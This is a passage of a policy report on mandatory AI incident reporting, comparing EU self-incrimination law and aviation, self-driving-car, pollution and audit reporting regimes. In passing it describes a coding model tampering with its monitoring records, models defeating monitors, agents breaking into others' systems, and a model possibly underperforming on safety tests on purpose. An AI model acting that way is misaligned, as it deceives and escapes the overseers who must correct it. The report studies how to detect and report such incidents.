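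The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, gives individuals more protection. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness during a takeover battle in which the company illegally supported its own share price. British law required him to answer government inspectors' questions or risk prison. Prosecutors later spent three days reading his answers to a jury. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that this use of his answers had made his trial unfair, and that the public interest in prosecuting complex fraud couldn't justify it.

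The court objected only to the use of the answers in a criminal trial, not to the inspectors' questions. It also held that the privilege doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant. A model's logs would usually fall into that category because the company's systems produce them before any official asks a question, but a statement that the engineer had to write about her own conduct would not.

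According to Lonardo's *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court*, *DB v Consob* (2021) was the first case in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether individuals have a right to silence in administrative investigations. Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and a further €50,000 for failing to cooperate, because he had repeatedly postponed his hearing and then declined to answer questions.

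According to eucrim's *CJEU Delivers Landmark Judgment on Right to Silence in Administrative Punitive Proceedings*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an individual may stay silent in an administrative case that could end in a penalty of a criminal nature, even if national law calls the penalty administrative. The Court also held that an individual may stay silent if prosecutors could later use the answers to convict that person of a crime. The right doesn't excuse refusing to appear at a hearing or using delaying tactics, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021).

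Italy's government argued that the narrower *Orkem* rule should also apply to individuals. The Court disagreed, as Pereira de Sousa (2021) notes, so a person can refuse some purely factual questions that a company would have to answer.

For AI, this matters mostly outside the Commission's own cases, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers but not their employees. If the engineer had knowingly left a model running inside a customer's servers, she might fear prosecution under a national hacking law. She could then refuse to answer an official's questions about what she did. It is less certain whether she could also refuse to answer her employer when it asks in order to complete its own report. The company would still have to report what it could learn from the logs and other staff.

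### Is a required report a compelled answer?

No EU court appears to have ruled on self-incrimination under the AI Act. There has been little time for a case, since the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Unlike an Article 91 request, the duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the company first. It applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk and is meant to let officials respond to harm. The Commission could therefore argue that *Orkem*, which concerned questions put to a suspected company, doesn't apply.

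The Strasbourg court used similar reasoning in *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007). Speed cameras had photographed two men's cars, and British law required each owner to name the driver. One admitted he was driving and was convicted; the other refused and was fined for refusing. The court found no violation. It reasoned that people who choose to drive accept certain duties because cars can kill, and that the police had asked for only one limited piece of information. A company that chooses to sell a powerful model arguably accepts similar duties, but it has to disclose far more in an incident report than a driver's name.

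The company's best reply is that a duty to report puts it under the same pressure as a duty to answer questions, because it can be fined for failing to do either. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act addresses this problem for data breaches. A company must notify the regulator of a breach, but the authorities can use the notification to fine that company only if it consents. The AI Act has no such clause for general-purpose models.

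The dispute may not matter in most cases, because an incident report needn't contain a confession. A careful company can have a serious incident without breaking the law. Under the final Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the initial report covers facts such as dates, harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The Commission could demand these facts under *Orkem* anyway.

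The final report is riskier for the company, because its root-cause analysis must cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", meaning safeguards against large-scale harm. If the company writes that its monitor missed the break-in because staff had turned off the alerts to save computing time, it is stating a fact, but it also comes close to admitting that it breached its duty to mitigate systemic risk. Under *Orkem*, the company would probably have to disclose what the staff did, but could leave out any conclusion that this broke the law.

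Signing the Code could weaken a company's claim to protection. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool. The Commission might therefore argue, following *Dalmine*, that a signatory chose to provide the root-cause analysis. The company could answer that the Act requires it to report relevant information and that the Code only fills in the details.

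### Does an order restricting a model count as punishment?

The privilege against self-incrimination probably doesn't apply to an order to withdraw a dangerous model. *Orkem* protects a company from having to admit an infringement that the Commission must prove, and the Commission may not have to prove one to order a withdrawal. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". If a company reported that its model could defeat its monitor, a withdrawal might meet that condition even if the company had followed every rule.

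The human-rights cases support the same conclusion. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, European courts look at how the law classifies it, whether its purpose is to punish and deter, and how severe it is. Withdrawing a model could cost a company far more than a fine, but its purpose is to protect the public, and the Commission doesn't need to show that anyone was at fault.

The company still has reason to be careful when it answers questions about a possible withdrawal, because the Commission could use the same answers to support a fine. The company would be safest raising the *Orkem* objection when the Commission asks the question, rather than months later when the Commission imposes the fine.

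The Commission's July rules complicate this by adding a second route. Before it opens a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. An admission would help the Commission make that finding, so a company could rely on *Orkem* if officials tried to make it admit a breach. The Commission could still use the facts in the company's incident report.

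Such an order could also stop a planned release, so it might apply to the engineer's coding model if her company were about to start selling it in Europe. The regulation does not limit how long the order can last.

A developer might challenge the power itself. The EU's legislators authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its fining procedure, and it generally can't use such rules to add something essential to a law. Blocking a model seems to be more than a procedural detail, particularly since Article 93 already covers restrictions. The Commission could respond that a fining procedure is of little use if the harm happens before it ends. No court appears to have considered the point.

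### How much evidence does a restriction need?

EU law lets officials act on uncertain evidence, within limits. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines that people need. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the court upheld the ban. It ruled that authorities can act before a danger is fully proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they must first assess the science as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

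This approach makes a developer's tentative warning fairly useful. If a company reports that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability and attaches rising test scores, the Commission has some scientific basis for a temporary limit. If the company gave the warning without any evidence, the Commission would need to find out what it was based on, perhaps by testing the model itself. The Commission could also disagree with a company's conclusion that a model is safe, as the EU did with its committee's advice, but it would have to give its own scientific reasons.

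### Fines

A fine under Article 101 is much more likely to count as criminal in nature. The European Commission's *Article 101* text requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it requires fines to be "dissuasive". These requirements and the size of the possible fines suggest that the fine is a punishment, even though an administrative body imposes it.

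A developer would still get only the *Orkem* protection, because the Court of Justice has kept its rule for companies separate from its rule for individuals. The Strasbourg court might eventually require more, but it remains unsettled whether companies have the full privilege under human-rights law.

Developers could also object that the Commission both investigates and decides the case. Companies made this argument in cartel cases, and the EU courts rejected it. *Procedural Rights and Issues* (2001) explains that the courts reasoned that the Commission isn't a tribunal and that a company gets an independent hearing when it appeals to a court. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

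### The right to respond

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives AI providers the procedural rights that EU product-safety law already gave other businesses. *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) sets out those rights. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, send it to the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

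An order that cited only "the provider's incident report" would probably not state exact grounds. The Commission would need to identify the finding it relied on and explain why that finding made the restriction necessary.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the engineer's company received both a proposed withdrawal and preliminary findings on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have until at least 15 March to respond to the proposed withdrawal and until at least 22 March to respond to the findings. The minimum period is shorter for a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal might damage the company's business more than a fine.

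A company facing a fine also receives every document the Commission mentions in its findings, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file. A company facing only a withdrawal request doesn't get this access under the July rules, and would have to rely on its general right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to see its own file.

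### Secrecy and the Code's wording on fault

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the AI Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that keeps it adequately protected. California's Attorney General therefore couldn't get an incident report that OpenAI had filed in Brussels just by asking for it.

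None of this stops the Commission from using a report against the company that sent it. The European Commission's text of *Recital 167* lists the effective implementation of the Act and the integrity of administrative proceedings among the purposes of confidentiality, alongside the protection of trade secrets. The July rules also expressly preserve the Commission's ability to disclose and use what it needs to prove an infringement.

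According to a commentary published by the Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), Article 78 favours companies too much, because regulators must meet an undefined test of strict necessity while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming secrecy. The July 2026 rules address part of this criticism. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, by a deadline. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

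Companies that signed the Code of Practice accept in its final recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is more than SB 53 offers a developer, but it is weaker than it looks, because it appears in the Code's introductory recitals rather than its commitments and records the companies' view rather than the Commission's. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission has confirmed only that it is an adequate way to show compliance. A company could argue that this endorsement binds the Commission to the wording, but the argument is untested.

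Even if the Commission fully accepted the recital, it could still rely on the dates, the logs and the root-cause analysis, though it couldn't argue that a company had admitted fault simply by filing a report. The recital also covers only serious incidents and doesn't mention Model Reports, so the Commission could quote a company's reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk if those reasons turned out to be wrong.

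### Compared with the United States

A company has slightly more protection in Europe, where it can refuse to admit an infringement, than in the United States, where it has no privilege against self-incrimination. Individuals also have more protection in Europe. In the United States, L. O. Ward lost his case over the Oklahoma oil spill largely because Congress had called his penalty civil. European courts give much less weight to that label and have treated even small traffic fines as criminal. These differences matter little for a restriction on a model, because courts in both places would probably let officials use the facts in a developer's report to prevent harm.

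## What happened in other industries when reports had consequences?

Pilots and air traffic controllers report many more mistakes when they trust that nobody will punish them for it, but those reports aren't necessarily more accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in India, where auditors described factory pollution much more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. There is little evidence about companies that could lose their main product because of what they report, as an AI developer might. The closest case is Cruise, a self-driving car company that left the worst part of a crash out of its reports and lost its California permits within weeks.

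| Case | Who reports | Required by law? | What the evidence measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation reports to NASA | Individuals | No | Number of reports |
| Danish aviation reports | Mostly individuals | Yes, since 2001 | Number of reports |
| Cruise's crash reports | A company | Yes | One company's omissions |
| Disclosures to the US environmental regulator | Companies | No | Later compliance and inspections |
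| US toxic-release figures | Companies | Yes | Accuracy |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Auditors | Yes | Accuracy, and pollution itself |

### Why US pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had told its own pilots about the incident, but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

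The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and punishes pilots who break them, started a reporting programme in April 1975 that achieved almost nothing. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they distrusted the FAA, which they believed had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near-collisions. The FAA had also run a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the scheme's immunity after about a year, and the scheme collapsed because too few people kept reporting.

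The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, to collect the reports. The FAA has since acknowledged that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. It passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included, and removes names from all other reports before the FAA sees them.

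Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. That figure comes from supporters of the scheme who were testifying to Congress, and there was no comparison group. But the FAA seems to have offered to waive punishment in its own failed programme too, which suggests that the promise alone wasn't enough and that pilots also needed to believe that whoever read a report couldn't use it against them.

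### What the waiver covers

At first, if anyone reported an incident to NASA within five days, the FAA generally wouldn't discipline anybody involved in it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

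Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the first claim. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about a report within the 45-day limit, and he blamed other faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. On his figures, the waiver was the main obstacle in perhaps 37 of the 116 cases. The scheme's managers also checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

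The two sides compromised by protecting only the person who files the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. The FAA can't use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also waives the filer's penalty for some violations that it discovers by other means.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction on 1 March and descends 500 feet too low, and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a report by 11 March, the mistake was inadvertent, no accident or crime was involved, and the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years. This protection goes further than the use bars in the cyber-incident law, because it applies even though the evidence came from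 radar rather than her report. The FAA can still ground a pilot whose mistake shows that she isn't competent to fly.

Narrowing the waiver didn't stop people reporting. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Much of that growth may be due to other changes, such as online forms and airlines forwarding reports from their internal systems. Still, the scheme doesn't seem to have needed the blanket immunity of 1976 to survive.

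These totals don't measure how accurate the reports are. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency "does not verify or validate reports". A pilot who wants the waiver also has a reason to describe a deliberate shortcut as a slip.

Officials can use such reports without checking every detail because they mostly look for hazards that they can then inspect themselves. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night when controllers told him he could descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before someone told him it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. The FAA didn't need to know who the pilot was or decide whether he or the controller was at fault.

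### Denmark's law of 2001

A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report events that may have affected air safety, and they can be fined if they don't. In return, the authorities can't prosecute them on the basis of their reports, and anyone who leaks a report commits an offence. The protection applies if the person reports within 72 hours, and it doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* also lists gross negligence as an exclusion.

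Advocates of confidential, non-punitive reporting laws often cite Denmark, where air traffic reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under such a law. Those figures come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic provider, quoted in a guide to reporting by GAIN Working Group E, a group of airlines, unions and regulators. Official figures support the higher number. The Danish regulator's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) lists 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, were air traffic reports.

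This sixtyfold rise probably exaggerates what legal protection can do. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity together, so nobody can separate their effects. The regulator also gave controllers a list of events to report, including equipment failures that were nobody's fault. Pilots, who already had an established reporting form, filed just over 75% more reports under the new law. Reports are also more likely to multiply many times over when an organisation starts with almost none and asks for reports of everything. Belgium's air traffic provider, skeyes, says it gets 20 times as many reports as it did 15 years ago, and it asks staff to report events "no matter how trivial".

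Denmark's experience before the law may be better evidence. Christensen (2007) recounts in *Learning from Incidents* that in 1997 the freedom-of-information law forced the Danish regulator, where he was a director, to reveal what the reports contained. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The main change was publicity rather than punishment, although one country over two years is still a small sample. Reporting was voluntary at the time, so people who objected could stop.

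A rising count of reports can also make an industry look more dangerous. Denmark ran a campaign in autumn 2002 about aircraft and vehicles entering runways by mistake. In Christensen's figures, reports of this in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Pilots could easily have learned to recognise and report the problem, and then stopped causing it. But the figures would look the same if pilots had become careless in 2003 and then lost interest in filing reports.

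### Could AI engineers report as pilots do?

Both aviation systems protect individuals far more than companies. A controller who reports his own mistake may save his job, and his employer usually loses little. But when the engineer's company reports that its coding model altered monitoring records, it puts its product at risk. The aviation evidence is therefore a good reason to protect the engineer if she reports what she found, but a weaker reason to expect that protecting the company would make it more candid.

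Anonymity would also be much harder to provide for AI developers. NASA receives over 100,000 reports a year, so a pilot who misheard a clearance is difficult to identify once NASA has removed her name. Only a few companies train frontier models. If a report mentioned an in-house coding model that had tampered with its monitor for weeks, people in the industry might quickly guess the company. An official would also need to know which model a report described in order to restrict it, whereas the FAA could fix the Las Vegas procedure without knowing who had complained.

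The more useful idea from aviation is to separate punishing a mistake from preventing the next one. According to SKYbrary, an employer in Denmark can retrain an air traffic controller after a report, limit the positions he works or remove him from duty, as long as the purpose isn't to punish him. An AI law could similarly spare a company a fine for what it reports while allowing an official to stop the model. That would work less well than it does for controllers if the company feared losing the model far more than the fine. SB 53's fines are so small that a promise to waive them would be worth very little to OpenAI.

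The drop in Danish reports after 1997 supports the decision by California, New York and Illinois to keep incident reports confidential. Developers couldn't lawfully stop reporting as Danish pilots did, but they could interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" more narrowly and file fewer reports.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing the street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, according to Local News Matters (2024).

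The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems within one day and again after ten. Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024) describes both deadlines. Cruise met them, but left out of both reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. It added this in an update the following month.

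Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, so the short deadline doesn't explain the omission. A developer that has 72 hours to report an AI incident, however, might honestly not know the most important fact yet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had shown it a video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a bad internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned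 the dragging aloud.

Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The other penalties took longer:

- California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, settled with Cruise in 2024 for $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order, a settlement with binding terms, that September. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting, and the NHTSA order records that a review of its earlier crash reports had led it to amend four.
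- In November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 fine under an agreement to defer prosecution, which lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024).

The omission was the basis for both federal penalties and one of the reasons for the suspension. We can't tell whether an honest report would have saved the permits. The car dragged a person it had failed to notice, which is a good reason to take similar cars off the road, and Cruise's own recall suggests that the software needed fixing. The crash alone may have lost the company its permits, even if the report then damaged its credibility. All the penalties together came to about $2.1 million, surely much less than the cost of halting the service.

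This is the strongest reason to doubt that fines for bad reports will make AI companies candid. If a full report could lead to a company losing its product, and an incomplete one would add only a small fine, a company that expects not to be caught has reason to leave things out. The possibility of criminal prosecution weakens that reason somewhat. The charge against Cruise matches a general federal law against falsifying records, which would probably also cover an AI developer's reports to a federal agency.

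Cruise was also unusually easy to catch because the crash happened on a city street, it had a victim, and the car filmed it. Hugging Face likewise had its own records of the attack against it. But if the engineer's company left the altered records out of its quarterly summary, no one outside the company would have similar evidence to compare it with. Omissions of that kind are also missing from the historical record, so we can't use Cruise's case to estimate how often other companies hide something successfully.

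### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995 the EPA, the US environmental regulator, has offered lower fines to companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. If a company saved $40,000 by not installing a filter, and the EPA would normally add $100,000 as punishment, a company that meets every condition pays only the $40,000. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. It also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, so a refinery like Union Oil's couldn't get a lower fine for violations shown in its discharge reports.

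*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, 2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations under this policy with similar ones that hadn't. Regulators afterwards shifted enforcement away from the disclosers. The disclosers went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was warranted.

Companies in the study chose whether to disclose, however, and a manager who had already decided to clean up a plant might both report its violations and fix them. Matching similar facilities reduces this problem but can't account for a manager's intentions. Inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations, which could make compliance look better than it is, although the improvement in environmental performance suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

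*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same pair, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Individual disclosures may not have been worth much, though, since *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies typically reported less serious violations than those the EPA discovered itself.

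The main finding applies poorly to mandated self-reports. A voluntary disclosure sets a company apart because other companies in the same position kept quiet. When every developer has to report an incident, filing shows only that the company obeyed the law. An official would learn more from information the company wasn't required to include, such as OpenAI's finding that it might not catch Astra deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

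Rewarding candid developers with fewer inspections would also be risky. If the EPA wrongly trusts one plant out of thousands, the usual result is some extra pollution. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so regulators couldn't average out their mistakes, and one mistake might involve a model that helps people make weapons. The link between enforcement and disclosure is more relevant, because a developer that expects officials to look at its logs anyway has less to lose by describing them first.

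### Toxic-release figures

The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to the AI laws, because Congress made it compulsory. Since 1987, many US plants have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. Reporting a large number isn't itself a violation, but it can still cost a company money. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the first release of the figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the EPA published it.

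Companies therefore had a reason to report less pollution, whether or not they produced less. The first of two tests in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported releases with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. When companies reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

A mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings doesn't prove that any one plant lied. Suppose a plant reports that it has halved its emissions of a chemical, but a monitor two miles away records a drop of only 10%. The report could still be accurate if traffic and other plants produce most of that chemical. Plants may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so an honest plant with a poor method could be badly wrong.

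The second test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many large sets of numbers. When figures range from very small to very large, about 30% usually begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitors' readings followed it, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid didn't. Rounding or standard estimation formulas might explain some of the mismatch, so the test is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving fraud.

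Digit tests won't help with AI incidents, because a few companies filing a few reports a year produce too few numbers. The comparison with monitors is more useful. If OpenAI reported losing control of its agents 80 times one year and 40 times the next, its safeguards might have improved, or it might have run fewer tests or adopted a narrower definition. To tell which, an official would need a figure that OpenAI hadn't produced, such as the number of break-ins recorded by the owners of the systems its agents reached. No one routinely collects such figures for AI.

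### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, which can close plants that break the limits. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported too many violations risked losing customers.

Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly picked about half for a new system that made four changes:

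1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the improvement.

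The plants' average emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Their operators presumably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. Reporting can therefore become more honest even when reports have serious consequences, as long as the people writing them don't suffer those consequences.

Because the plants were assigned to groups at random, this is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures from aviation. Its main limit is that the researchers made the changes together, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random and how much from paying them differently or checking their work.

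The finding is relevant to the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The law has rules on auditors' independence, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Even without a bonus for a favourable report, an auditor has a reason to write one if it knows that it will lose next year's contract over an unfavourable one. AI auditors have only a few developers to work for, so losing one could matter more to them than losing one plant mattered to auditors in Gujarat.

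Random assignment would be harder in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and some of them already work for the developers. Paying auditors from a central fund and having someone repeat part of the work don't require many qualified testers. But repeating a capability test is less straightforward than measuring a chimney again, since two competent teams can get different results from the same model, as OpenAI and Irregular did with Astra. Records of events are easier to check, because a second auditor could compare the engineer's report with the logs, as long as the company had kept a copy that the model couldn't rewrite.

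## How candid and complete are AI developers' reports?

Nobody outside the companies and a few government offices can yet tell how honest the mandated self-reports are, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. In public, the largest developers reveal a good deal about their tests, but they often change their safety promises without listing the changes. In 2026 three of them took months to disclose that their AI had been involved in a break-in. The reporting duties are also too new for a proper before-and-after comparison, since Europe's began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

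### Transparency scores before SB 53

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few measures of developers' transparency that go back several years. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses major security incidents involving its model. Seven companies prepared their own answers, and the researchers worked out the answers for the other six from public sources. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

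The researchers had rewritten most of the test, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became much less open. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and some became harder. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

There is better evidence that companies became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. A few companies also stopped disclosing some information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

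The 2025 scores don't measure the effect of the reporting laws, because they cover each company's main model as of May 2025. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but that may be because more open companies were more willing to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

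Two of the findings affect whether officials can rely on the reports. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so an official often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 regularly issued incident reports.

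### Promises to report incidents

Incident reporting allows a more direct comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, collected public documents and survey answers from nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and seven outside experts graded the companies. One of the 37 indicators covers incident reporting and notices to governments. The institute used the same indicator in late 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The table gives its findings for the five US developers.

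| Developer | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No incident-reporting framework found; a promise to tell the US government if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards | A procedure for classifying incidents and reporting them by the legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | No framework or promise found | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | No framework found; an aim to tell governments of an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | The same aim |
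| Meta | No framework or promise found | Summaries of risk from internal use for the authorities, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | No framework or promise found | No information found |

SB 53 very probably explains Anthropic's change, because the company wrote its new procedure to comply with the California and EU laws. Meta's promise also closely resembles the internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's answer is odd, because California has required it to report critical safety incidents since January. It may have been describing only its voluntary policy, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company's own rules include it.

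The institute's 2026 entry for Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier promise about stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has dropped it, the US government no longer gets early notice about capabilities, although California now gets notice about incidents.

Developers may now be telling each other more about capabilities than they have to tell the states. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern" through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies had shared what. A rival could therefore learn months before a state does that a model can help design a pathogen.

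The indicator measures what companies promise and publish, so a company could score well and still leave incidents out of its reports. The evidence also predates the summer's hacking incidents.

### Has anyone checked compliance with SB 53?

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that California therefore has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

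In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the most substantial study of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Ziosi and colleagues wrote it to help California implement the law rather than to grade companies on it. They concluded that the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They disclosed that one of them has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few people know this field well.

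Without audits, most of the checking comes from the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's main defence was that a "High" cybersecurity rating called for extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

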